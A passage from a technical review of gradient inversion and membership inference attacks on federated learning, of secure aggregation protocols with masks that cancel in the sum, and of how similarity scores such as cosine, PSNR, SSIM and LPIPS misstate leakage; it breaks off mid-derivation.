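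Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 107 publications and sorted attackers into eight threat models. They consider FedSGD with a ResNet and small batches most vulnerable to gradient matching, which is not guaranteed to converge. They are less reassuring than Du and colleagues because, in some recent attacks, malicious servers make changes that clients can hardly detect, and because image-similarity scores often understate how much leaks.

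Guo and colleagues compared attacks on 64 images from each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the CelebA faces), again mostly on ResNet-18. They found that gradient matching needs no special access but performs poorly, that attacks using an image generator have too many extra requirements, and that attacks by malicious servers work well but are easy to detect. They advise clients to use large batches, several local steps and complex networks without sigmoid activations, and to inspect each model they receive.

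### Batch size and resolution

Gradient matching has to find B images that together produce the observed averaged gradient. Du and colleagues count the unknowns and equations in this problem. If each image has D values and the gradient has d entries, the attacker has B × D unknowns and d equations. When B × D is larger than d, some change to the images leaves the gradient the same, so even a perfect match may be the wrong batch. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 33 photos have more values than a network of 4.9 million weights has gradient entries. The proof covers only small changes to the images, and an attacker can partly make up for missing equations with general knowledge of what photos look like.

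The search usually fails well before the batch contains more values than the update. On CIFAR-10, the average LPIPS, which is higher when reconstructions look less like the originals, rose from 0.034 for batches of 5 to 0.093 for 20 and 0.117 for 50. Fifty CIFAR-10 photos have only 153,600 values, and even a small modern network has millions of weights.

Some images in a batch appear to be much more exposed than others, although Du and colleagues argue that the average is a fair summary because images in a batch come out about equally well. In their experiments, they counted an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 and its LPIPS below 0.1. In batches of 20, only 4% of images leaked, but the most exposed image leaked 47.5% of the time. In batches of 50, no images leaked under plain gradient matching, but an attack with a generator still exposed the most exposed image in 7.5% of cases.

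Batches with repeated labels are harder still to reconstruct. In a CIFAR-10 batch of four, Guo and colleagues got a PSNR of 22.0 when all the labels differed and 14.0 when all four were the same. Images of the same class produce gradients in nearly the same direction, which makes each image's contribution hard to separate.

Higher resolution, like a larger batch, adds unknowns. A 224 × 224 photo has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one. Du and colleagues found that gradient matching did well only below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images per batch. Fine detail disappeared first. Reconstructions of clock photos showed the outline of the clock but not the time, and numbers and text were lost. They suggest that a classifier's gradient mostly reflects features of the class, which would explain why details that don't affect the class, often the private part of a picture, go missing.

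### Local steps

A FedAvg client that takes U plain gradient steps passes through weights $w_0 = \theta^{(t)}, w_1, \dots, w_U$. Dividing its update by $-\eta$ gives

$$\frac{w_0 - w_U}{\eta} = \nabla\ell(w_0) + \nabla\ell(w_1) + \dots + \nabla\ell(w_{U-1}).$$

The server knows only $w_0$ among the weights on the right, so it can match only the first term, and the other terms distort the reconstruction more as U grows. Du and colleagues measured this distortion on CIFAR-10 with four images, using the whole batch in every step. LPIPS, which is higher when the reconstruction looks less like the original, was 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight.

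A server that knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data can simulate the client's training inside the attack. Guo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with two passes and batches of 16. The reconstructed images had a PSNR of 15.2 with the right settings, 13.7 with wrong ones, and 11.6 when the server treated the update as a single gradient. They concluded that ordinary FedAvg by itself resists gradient matching.

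However, this protection depends on how much data a client has. A client that trains for one pass over ten photos with a batch size of ten takes only one step, so it gets none of this protection. Du and colleagues used such a client as the victim when they tested defences.

### Stage of training

Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks throughout 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. The networks leaked mainly in the early rounds. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 after about round 15.

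They attribute this to a lack of smoothness. In a trained network, a small change to the image can change the gradient sharply, so a search that moves in small steps gets stuck. Guo and colleagues propose a different cause, and both could be true. They suggest that a trained network gives similar gradients for different images, which leaves the search with less information to tell the images apart.

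### Architecture and normalisation

Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers and add it back later. They help training by letting gradients flow backwards along more paths, but these paths also carry more information about the input. When Du and colleagues cut any one skip connection in ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, LPIPS, which measures how different the reconstructed image looks from the original, rose above 0.1.

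Evidence conflicts on whether deeper networks make reconstruction harder. Guo and colleagues recovered a single image from ResNet-50 less well than images in a batch of 64 from ResNet-18, which they attribute to the rougher search in deeper networks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, used a stronger search and found the opposite. On medical images in batches of 32, the PSNR of their reconstructions rose from 17.7 with 10 layers to 18.9 with 34. A deeper network gives the attacker more equations, but these may help only if the search can use them.

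Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's gradient depends on the other images. In inference mode, it uses stored averages instead, which removes this dependence. Many published attacks were tested on clients training in inference mode, which real clients normally don't do. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that an attack on a standard ResNet-18 worked in inference mode but failed in training mode. Moving the normalisation before the activation and the convolution made the attack work in training mode too.

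The same study tested newer networks on ImageNet photos with one image per batch, known labels and no dropout (random switching-off of neurons). Only Swin-T, an image transformer, gave a partly recognisable picture, and with two images per batch the result was almost noise. The standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, gave only noise. ViT-B/16 first cuts the photo into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges each into one vector, which destroys much of the information about where things are.

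Older tests often ran networks designed for larger images on tiny ones without adapting them, which preserved detail that the networks would discard in normal use. Adapting the first layer of ConvNeXt to small images raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points and left it resistant to the reconstruction attack. But Swin-T and its successor remained vulnerable on small images even after adaptation, so designing a network for accuracy doesn't always protect privacy.

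### What the attacker knows

Du and colleagues rank the assumptions in the literature from easy to hard to meet:

- Level 0: the update, the model and the size of the data.
- Level 1: general facts, such as that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.
- Level 2: the distribution of the client's data.
- Level 3: the client's training settings.
- Level 4: the client's batch statistics.
- Level 5: the power to tamper with the model.

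The server can sometimes calculate the batch statistics. Clients that use batch normalisation may send back its stored averages, which they update by a fixed rule. If the rule gives the new batch a weight γ, then

$$m_{\text{batch}} = \frac{m_{\text{new}} - (1-\gamma)\,m_{\text{old}}}{\gamma}.$$

If each new batch has weight γ = 0.1 in the running average, a move from 0.50 to 0.53 reveals that the batch mean was 0.8. The attacker can then favour images that reproduce this mean. If the client doesn't share its averages, the attacker can't learn the batch mean this way.

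A generator trained on similar pictures also helps reconstruction, but much of the resulting image can be invented. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the generator still produced plausible images of the right class from the label.

### Missing information or a failed search?

To test how much extra knowledge could help, *Practical Feasibility* started the search from the client's true image with noise added. For the resistant networks, the search recovered the object only when at least 40% of the pixels were already correct. *Practical Feasibility* interprets such failures as strong evidence that the gradients contain no extractable information about the images.

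The tests don't fully support this conclusion, because they all used gradient matching. If the server can repeat the client's computation, the true image matches the gradient exactly. A search that ends with a poor match has therefore missed a better one, and the gradient may still contain the information needed to reconstruct the image.

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because they did not match the gradients closely enough. On a small network, one such attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, whereas the distance for the true image stayed below 0.1 even after they shifted every pixel by 6% of its range. Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values and damps steps that would overshoot. It uses neither batch statistics nor a generator. On ResNet10 with pre-trained weights, it reached a PSNR of 20.1 on ImageNet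 with batches of 16, and 19.0 with batches of 64. On images of lung and colon tissue, it reached 18.4 after one local step and 13.6 after twelve. The attack took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the tissue images FedLeak reconstructed strongly resembled the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. The average LPIPS was 0.34, which Du and colleagues would count as failure, so the two groups' disagreement is partly about what counts as success. FedLeak weakened sharply when the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, and failed with three.

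### Where the exact attacks fit

Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious server can calculate only a single image exactly, and only from a shallow model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since recovered most of a batch of 128 ImageNet photos. They conclude that earlier work underestimated the leak. The two sides have mostly tested different things:

| Work | Network | Data | Batch and local training |
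|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18 and other image networks | Photos | 1 to 100 images, up to 10 steps |
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly ResNet-18 | Photos, faces | 1 to 64 images, up to 5 passes |
| *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* | Modern image networks | Photos | Mostly one image |
| Fan and colleagues | ResNet10 to ViT | Photos, medical images | 16 to 64 images, up to 12 steps |
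| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Two layers, random weights | Photos, characters, sensor data | 64 to 256 examples, one step |
| Diana and colleagues | Weights set by the server | Tables | 2,048 records, one step per round |
| Gong and colleagues | Four-layer convolutional network, weights set by the server | Photos | 32 to 256 images |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Large transformers | Text | 1 to 16 short texts |

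The sceptical evaluations are most convincing for detailed photos and a modern image network in training mode, where none of the 2026 exact attacks has shown success. They did not test tables or text, so they provide little evidence about either. A network that begins with a fully connected layer is a favourable setting for attacks on photos, but it is a normal choice for tables. A hospital that trains such a network on patient records with FedSGD is close to the attackers' test conditions. Larger batches and local steps may protect less in these networks, because SPEAR++ succeeded on FedAvg updates computed from 150 photos.

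Two of the exact attacks need a malicious server, and researchers disagree about whether clients would notice it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a statistical check of the weights before training, while Carletti and colleagues point to changes that are hard to detect.

### What a failed reconstruction leaves open

To reconstruct an image, an attacker has to find it among all possible images. In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate record and can skip this search, which is the step that usually fails. The attacking server computes the gradient that the candidate would have produced, then checks whether the update looks more like updates that include the candidate or ones that don't. The answer is a single bit, whereas a 32 × 32 colour photo takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, so an update that reveals too little to reconstruct the photo may still reveal whether the photo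 was used in training.

The attacker needs a baseline for this comparison. In one of Guo and colleagues' batches of four, an image's gradient had a cosine similarity of −0.03 with the gradient of the batch that contained it. When all four images had the same label, the similarity was 0.95, but an image of that class from outside the batch might have scored as high. The attacker therefore has to simulate batches with and without the candidate image, for example using public data.

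The averaging that defeats reconstruction can make property inference easier. Suppose each example's gradient is a part c that all the client's examples share, plus an individual part that varies independently with mean zero. Averaging 64 examples leaves c unchanged but reduces the individual parts to about an eighth of their typical size. If c reflects the patients' sex or the hospital's scanner, a larger batch makes that property easier to detect.

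Labels may leak before reconstruction begins. Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the correct labels, as did *Practical Feasibility*, on the grounds that other methods can usually recover them. Fan and colleagues estimated the number of examples in each class from the gradient of the last layer. If the model classifies diseases, the labels are patients' diagnoses, and the server can learn them without reconstructing any scans.

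## Secure aggregation: masks that cancel in the sum

Every attack described so far starts from one client's update. The server doesn't need to see that update, because FedSGD and FedAvg train the model using only the sum over all clients. Secure aggregation therefore hides the updates behind masks that cancel in this sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most later protocols build on. It is designed for phones, which often drop out and have costly bandwidth. Phones also can't contact each other directly, so the server relays every message between them.

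### Rounding the updates

Masking uses modular arithmetic on whole numbers, which wrap round at a limit R like the hours on a clock. Modulo 100, for example, 56 + 70 = 26 and 5 − 62 = 43. Each client therefore has to convert its update to whole numbers first. It can clip every entry to a fixed range, then shift, scale and round it to a whole number between 0 and K.

The sum of N such numbers can reach NK, so R must be at least NK + 1, or the sum could wrap round and give the server the wrong total. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, a number modulo R takes 26 bits, which makes a masked update about 1.6 times as long as an unmasked one. Keys and other messages bring the total to 1.73 times the unmasked length for an update with about a million entries. The rounding hardly affects the model if R is large enough. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) reports negligible loss with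 a modulus of at least $2^{32}$.

Weighted averages need one more step because the server can't weight masked updates individually. Before masking, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and appends that number as an extra entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

### Three clients

Suppose three clients each hold an update with a single entry between −1 and 1. Each client multiplies its entry by 10, adds 10 to make it non-negative, and works modulo 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99, which the lower-numbered client adds and the other subtracts. Say the masks are 62 for clients 1 and 2, 81 for clients 1 and 3, and 27 for clients 2 and 3.

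| Client | Update | As a whole number | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 13 | + 62 + 81 | 56 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 5 | − 62 + 27 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 17 | − 81 − 27 | 9 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 35 | 0 | 135, which is 35 modulo 100 |

The server adds the three messages and gets 35. It then subtracts the three shifts of 10 and divides by 10, which gives 0.5, the true sum. A real update has many entries, and the clients mask each one this way, using separate random numbers for each entry.

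### Why a message says nothing about its update

Take a single mask p that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to R − 1. A client with update x sends y = x + p modulo R. For every possible message c,

$$P(y = c \mid x) = P(p = c - x \bmod R) = \frac{1}{R}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the message has the same distribution whatever the update was, and an attacker who sees it alone learns nothing about the update. The wrap-around is essential because it ensures that no message is more extreme than any other. If a client added a mask between 0 and 99 in ordinary arithmetic, a message of 3 would show that the update was at most 3, and a message of 112 that it was at least 13.

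Together, the three messages reveal only that the true numbers add up to 35. The numbers 0, 20 and 15 also have this sum, and the masks 10, 46 and 60 would turn them into the same three messages. For every set of three numbers with the right sum, exactly 100 of the million possible sets of masks produce these messages. All sets of masks are equally likely, so the messages give the server no reason to prefer one of these sets of numbers to another. Bonawitz and colleagues state that, for any number of clients, the masked messages look like random numbers constrained only by their sum.

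One honest partner is enough to protect a client. If client 2 gives the server its update and its masks, the mask of 81 still hides client 1's update, and the server learns only that the updates of clients 1 and 3 sum to 30. If client 3 also colludes, the server can subtract both masks from 56 to get client 1's update, 13.

### Seeds, dropouts and a second mask

A mask is as long as the update, so a client with a thousand partners would have to exchange a thousand vectors of that length. Clients instead exchange short keys using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client i picks a secret number a and publishes $g^a$, where g is a public element of a large finite group. Client j picks a secret number b and publishes $g^b$. Both can compute $g^{ab}$, but the server, which relays the two public values, can't feasibly do so. The pair derives a short seed from $g^{ab}$ and expands it into the mask with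 a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient test can tell from random numbers.

Dropouts are a harder problem. If client 3 disconnects before sending its message, the server computes 56 + 70 = 26, whereas the values of clients 1 and 2 sum to 18. The difference of 8 comes from the two masks they share with client 3, which no longer cancel. The remaining clients could report the seeds they share with client 3, but some might drop out while doing so, and the server would need another round of repairs for each new dropout.

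Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with Shamir's secret sharing. Each client hides its secret key as the value at zero of a random polynomial and gives every other client one point on the curve. Any t points determine the polynomial and hence the key, while t − 1 points are compatible with every possible key. With t = 2, the curve is a straight line, and a line through one known point can have any value at zero. If client 3 drops out, any t remaining clients can send the server their points, and the server rebuilds client 3's key and removes the leftover masks.

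This repair creates a new leak. Client 3 may only have been slow. If its message of 9 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server computes 9 + 81 + 27 and gets 17, client 3's update. A malicious server could do this on purpose by claiming that client 3 had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask, made from a private seed $b_i$ that it also shares out among the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the seed that clients i and j have in common, and PRG is the generator, client i sends

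$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{PRG}(b_i) + \sum_{j>i} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{ij}) - \sum_{j<i} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{ij}) \pmod R .$$

For each client, the server may ask the others for either points for the private seed, if the client's message arrived, or points for its key, if it didn't. Honest clients never give out both. If client 3's private mask is 44, its message is 53 instead of 9, and a server that has rebuilt the pair masks gets only 61, which is the client's update, 17, plus the private mask.

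The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Each client sends its public keys to the server, which passes them on to the others.
2. Each client picks its private seed, splits the seed and its secret key into points, encrypts each point for the client that will hold it, and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update, and the server lists the clients whose updates arrived.
4. If the server might be malicious, the clients sign this list and check each other's signatures.
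5. The surviving clients send the points the server needs, and the server removes the remaining masks from the sum.

### What the proof covers

Suppose the server and fewer than t clients follow the protocol but pool everything they see. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that an efficient program, given only the colluders' own updates and the sum of the other clients' updates, could imitate this pooled view so closely that no efficient test could tell the difference. Anything the colluders can work out from the real messages, they could therefore also work out from that sum and their own updates. If fewer than t clients send a masked update, the colluders don't learn the sum either.

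Elkordy and colleagues write the guarantee as a statement about mutual information:

$$I\Big(\{y_i\};\{x_i\}\;\Big|\;\sum_i x_i,\; z_T\Big) = 0 ,$$

where $z_T$ is everything the colluding clients T know. For someone who already has the sum and the colluders' knowledge, the masked messages carry no further information about the individual updates. Strictly speaking, this equation describes masks that are truly random, as in the three-client example. Real masks come from seeds, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could calculate those seeds from the public keys. The proof for the real protocol rules out only attackers with feasible amounts of computing power.

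Protecting against a malicious server requires more safeguards. The server could tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and try to collect both of its secrets. The signed list in step 4 prevents this. An honest client signs only one list, while each of the C clients colluding with the server may sign two, so N clients produce at most N + C signatures. If 2t is greater than N + C, two different lists can't both have t signatures. With 100 clients, t = 67 protects against a malicious server colluding with up to 33 of them. The sum then contains at least 34 honest clients' updates, and the protocol still works if up to 33 clients drop out.

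The signatures help only if they belong to real participants. A server that could invent every other participant would receive all the points for its victim's secrets, so Bonawitz and colleagues assume a trusted registry of clients' identities. *MicroSecAgg* (Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2024) notes that fake clients threaten all protocols of this type once there are more of them than the threshold allows.

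The proof also doesn't guarantee that the sum is correct. Nobody sees individual updates, so a dishonest client can double its values, or send anything else, with little risk of discovery.

### The sum is not part of the guarantee

The security proof assumes that the attacker knows the sum, so it doesn't rule out the server learning something about a client from that sum, although people often think it does. In the three-client example, each number lies between 0 and 20, so a sum of 60 would reveal that all three clients held exactly 20, even if the protocol worked perfectly.

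Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that if a keyboard model's updates show which words a client typed, the server still learns that someone in the group typed a given word, but not who. They suggest adding noise where this isn't enough. How much a sum reveals about one client depends on the number of clients, the model and the data. A server that collects sums over many rounds can learn more than it would from a single sum.

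### Testing masked models

Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, checked the protection in practice. They divided CIFAR-10 photos among ten clients and gave the attacker a single client's model, as an eavesdropper on the connection might intercept it. The attacker then guessed, for 5,000 photos used in training and 5,000 others, whether each had been used. Its accuracy was:

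| Training photos | No masks | Protocol of 2017 | Choi and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 72.5% | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| 10,000 | 70.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 15,000 | 72.8% | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| 50,000 | 66.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

Guessing at random on 10,000 photos gives 50%, with a typical error of half a percentage point, so masking reduced the attack to chance. The proof already implies this result for any feasible attack on one masked model, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation worked. It can't show that the clients' photos were safe from the server, because the attacker never used the sum.

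### What goes wrong if clients reuse a mask

The guarantee assumes fresh masks in every round. Suppose client 1 reuses its masks in a second round, in which its number is 11 instead of 13. It sends 54, and the server subtracts the earlier message of 56, which cancels the masks and reveals that the client's number fell by 2. If the server also knows one of the two updates, or can assume that it was close to zero, it can work out the other.

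The 2017 protocol avoids this by repeating its key setup every round. It also has to repeat the setup because each round reveals one of each client's two secrets. After client 3 drops out, the server has client 3's key and could remove the pair masks from any later message client 3 made with the same key.

MicroSecAgg sets up its masks only once. In its basic version, client i keeps a constant secret mask $r_i$ and holds shares of the other clients' masks. The server needs only the total of the masks, which it can get from sums of shares without reconstructing any single mask. Giving the server this total directly would be unsafe, as Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues explain. If only client 1 drops out between two rounds, the difference between the two totals is $r_1$, which exposes all of client 1's past and future updates.

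The clients therefore put their masked updates in an exponent. In round k, every client computes the same public number H(k), which changes from round to round, and sends $H(k)^{x_i + r_i}$ instead of $x_i + r_i$. The server multiplies the messages, divides by $H(k)$ raised to the total of the masks, and obtains $H(k)$ raised to the sum of the updates. It then recovers the sum by taking a discrete logarithm, which means finding the exponent. This is feasible because the sum is small, but it isn't feasible for a single client's exponent $x_i + r_i$, which the mask makes enormous.

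*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a break of MicroSecAgg. An attacker intercepts a client's messages from two rounds, takes the discrete logarithm of each, and subtracts to remove the constant mask, as in the example with 56 and 54. But MicroSecAgg's security proof assumes that nobody can compute discrete logarithms this large. An attacker who could would also be able to compute the secret keys from the public ones in the 2017 protocol. Without the logarithms, the attacker can't cancel the mask, because the two messages have different bases, $H(k_1)$ and $H(k_2)$. The attack therefore works against a constant mask that clients simply add, but it doesn't break MicroSecAgg as its designers specified it.

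Zhang and colleagues note that MicroSecAgg's published code masks only one number, whereas an update has many. Extending it to a full update would be insecure if a client used the same secret and the same base for two entries. Dividing one message by the other would leave the base raised to the difference between the entries, and that difference is small enough to find. Zhang and colleagues assume a separate secret for each entry, which avoids this.

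Their recommended fix for reuse is sound in any case. Clients can keep a constant secret and combine it with the round number in a pseudorandom function to get a new mask each round. The server must then never receive the secret, even when a client drops out.

### Cutting the cost

The 2017 protocol gets slow in large groups because every client shares a mask with every other client. In Bonawitz and colleagues' tests with 1,000 clients and updates of 100,000 entries, the server computed for about 5 seconds when no clients dropped out. When 30% dropped out after sharing their keys, it computed for almost 7 minutes, because it had to rebuild the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining client.

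One remedy is for each client to share masks with only some of the others. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents such a protocol, in which each client's overhead grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of clients. Choi and colleagues link pairs of clients at random. With 500 clients, a tenth of whom dropped out, this reduced the server's computing time from 330 to 142 seconds. The surviving clients must all remain connected, directly or through other survivors. If they split into two groups with no link between them, the masks cancel within each group and the server can learn each group's smaller sum.

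Another remedy is to reduce the number of exchanges. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) criticises the 2017 protocol for using four communication rounds on setup in every training round, and proposes a single setup for all of training. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each client sends just one message per training round and can then go offline. The message contains a masked update for the server and encrypted points for a small committee of other clients. The committee members combine the points they receive, and the server uses the results to remove the total mask without learning any individual client's mask. With 1,000 clients, the server's computation took 0.31 seconds. The protocol also works against a malicious server, as long as colluders and dropouts together make up less than a third of the committee.

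DisAgg, the protocol of Mehmood and colleagues, replaces cancelling masks with secret sharing of the updates themselves. This works because points on polynomials can be added. Suppose the three clients from the example work modulo 101. Each hides its number as the value at zero of a random line, and the three lines are 13 + 40z, 5 + 71z and 17 + 22z. Committee member A receives the values at z = 1, which are 53, 76 and 39, and adds them to get 67. Member B receives the values at z = 2, which are 93, 46 and 61, and gets 99. The server receives only 67 and 99. These lie on the sum of the three lines, whose value at zero is 2 × 67 − 99 = 35, the sum of the clients' numbers. A single member learns nothing about any client, because the random slope acts as a uniform mask.

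But if both members collude, they can recover every client's number, for example 2 × 53 − 93 = 13. DisAgg's privacy therefore depends on how many committee members collude. Mehmood and colleagues choose the committee's size so that the chance of too many colluders is about one in a trillion. In their comparison, a tenth of all clients collude. If the number of colluding members stays within the chosen limit, they learn nothing about an update, however much computing power they have. The one-in-a-trillion figure assumes that the server follows the protocol and picks the committee at random. A malicious server could choose colluding clients, so protection against one would need randomness that the server doesn't control.

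Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg was 4.6 times faster than OPA for 100,000 clients on 5G connections with updates of 100,000 entries, but its committee members have to download more data. With a million clients and a million entries, DisAgg's fastest configuration would require each of its 1,607 committee members to download more than 12 gigabytes per round, compared with about 32 megabytes in OPA. With a larger committee, each member would download about 269 megabytes, and DisAgg would still be at least three times as fast as OPA.

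## What cosine similarity and other scores measure

Secure aggregation comes with a proof of what the server can learn from the messages. Most other masks have no such proof, so their designers report a score instead, usually the similarity between the masked and true updates or between an attacker's reconstruction and the client's data. They treat low similarity as a sign of privacy, but a message can look nothing like an update and still reveal it.

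### Comparing two updates

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average entry from all its entries. For u = (1, 2, 3) and v = (3, 2, 1), the cosine is 10/14 = 0.71, which is positive because all the entries are positive, but the correlation is −1 because one vector rises as the other falls. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between entries, here (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.7. Unlike the other two, it depends on scale. Multiplying v by ten leaves the cosine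 at 0.71 but raises the MSE to 405.

Subtracting the average matters when comparing an update with its masked message in secure aggregation. Most entries of an update are tiny, so after the shift that makes them non-negative they lie near the same whole number, while the masked entries are spread evenly from 0 to R − 1. The cosine similarity between the shifted update and the masked message is therefore about (R/2)/(R/√3) = 0.87, although the message reveals nothing about the update. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's average first, is about 0.

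MSE has a different weakness because it doesn't measure error relative to the size of the update. If a client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, the MSE between the true and masked updates is about σ², whatever the update is. An MSE of 0.01 could mean heavy noise on an update with entries near 0.001 or slight noise on one with entries near 5.

### Comparing two images

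For images, researchers usually convert the MSE between pixels into PSNR, where M is the largest possible pixel value:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Write $m_u$ and $m_v$ for the average pixel values of the two images, $V_u$ and $V_v$ for their variances, and $C_{uv}$ for their covariance, which is positive if both images tend to be bright in the same places. Then

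$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2m_u m_v + k_1)(2C_{uv} + k_2)}{(m_u^2 + m_v^2 + k_1)(V_u + V_v + k_2)} ,$$

where $k_1$ = 0.0001 and $k_2$ = 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1 prevent division by zero. SSIM runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. Software normally calculates it in small windows and averages the results.

Take a photo with an average pixel value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly the contrast of CIFAR-10. Suppose an attacker returns one of four pictures. With SSIM calculated over the whole image at once, the scores are:

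| What the attacker returns | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| A copy with 0.2 added to every pixel | 0.04 | 14 | 0.95 |
| A plain grey rectangle | 0.0625 | 12 | 0.01 |
| The photographic negative | 0.25 | 6 | −0.99 |

The negative has the worst scores in the table, but inverting it recovers the photo. The grey rectangle contains none of the photo's detail, yet its PSNR is only 2 dB below that of the brightened copy.

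LPIPS compares the features a trained network computes from two images, weighting the differences to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Unlike with PSNR and SSIM, a lower LPIPS means a better reconstruction.

None of these scores tracks human judgement of leakage closely. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, 2023) attacked 14 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and asked five people about each reconstruction. They ranked the classifiers by how often people recognised the picture and by each score. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. SSIM therefore put about 65% of the pairs of classifiers in the same order as people did, and LPIPS about 70%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

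The human standard is also narrow. For CIFAR-100, a picture counted as leaked if people picked its correct class from a list of 20, but the server can often infer the class from the update without reconstructing the picture.

The scores are also least consistent with each other on poor reconstructions, which are what defences aim to produce. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a correlation between SSIM and PSNR of 0.993 when poor reconstructions are excluded, but only 0.429 when they are included. Switching scores can therefore give a quite different result for a defence that degrades every reconstruction.

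A better score measures whether the attack exposes the sensitive information. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) points out that a blurred face may still identify someone, that a high SSIM may come from the background, and that a low average error over a table may hide the exact recovery of one sensitive column. It recommends adding a test of the specific harm, such as whether the picture lets someone re-identify the person. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn to navigate, reports both image scores and the share of the agent's actions that the attacker infers correctly.

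### One formula, three purposes

Attackers use cosine similarity or squared distance as an objective in gradient matching. A high cosine similarity between the gradients doesn't measure how much data has leaked, because the wrong data can also produce a closely matching gradient.

Evaluators use the same formulas to score an attack by comparing a reconstructed photo with the original, or a recovered update with the true one. The attacker can't compute these scores because it doesn't have the original. A high score is good evidence of a leak if an uninformed guess would have scored much lower. A low score shows only that this attack's result didn't closely match the original.

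Designers also use scores as evidence that a mask works, by comparing the masked message directly with what it is supposed to conceal, without involving an attacker. *FedPix* (2026), in which clients send synthetic or compressed versions of their data, compares both the transmitted version and an attacker's reconstruction with the original. The direct comparison is weaker evidence because it assumes an attacker would use the message exactly as it arrives.

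Some methods set the cosine between the true vector and its replacement in advance. In *FedHide* (Park and Yun, 2024), each client has data on a single class, such as one speaker's voice, and represents it by a vector of length 1 called a prototype. One of the methods Park and Yun compare replaces the prototype with a random vector that has a chosen cosine with it. They describe a lower cosine as more private.

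How low the cosine must be to hide a speaker depends on which other prototypes the attacker could match to the shared vector. Suppose the vectors have 512 entries and the attacker has a list of 1,211 speakers' true prototypes, pointing in random directions. The wrong prototypes then have cosines with the shared vector that average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512 = 0.044. If the cosine with the right prototype is chosen to be 0.2, that prototype is the closest match more than 99% of the time. Park and Yun also measure leakage by counting how often the shared vector is closest to its own prototype, which is much more informative than the cosine alone.

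Repeated rounds weaken the setting further. If the true prototype stayed the same for 100 rounds and the client drew a new random vector each time, the average of the 100 vectors would have a cosine of about 0.90 with the prototype, and the attacker would not need a list.

### From cosine to signal-to-noise ratio

When the mask is independent noise, a cosine converts into a statement about what an attacker can detect. Suppose the client sends y = x + n, where x is the true update and each of the d entries of n is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

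$$\langle x,y\rangle = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \langle x,n\rangle, \qquad \lVert y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\langle x,n\rangle + \lVert n\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\langle x,n\rangle$ averages zero, and $\lVert n\rVert^2$ is close to dσ², because it is a sum of d squares that average σ² each. Replacing both terms by their averages gives

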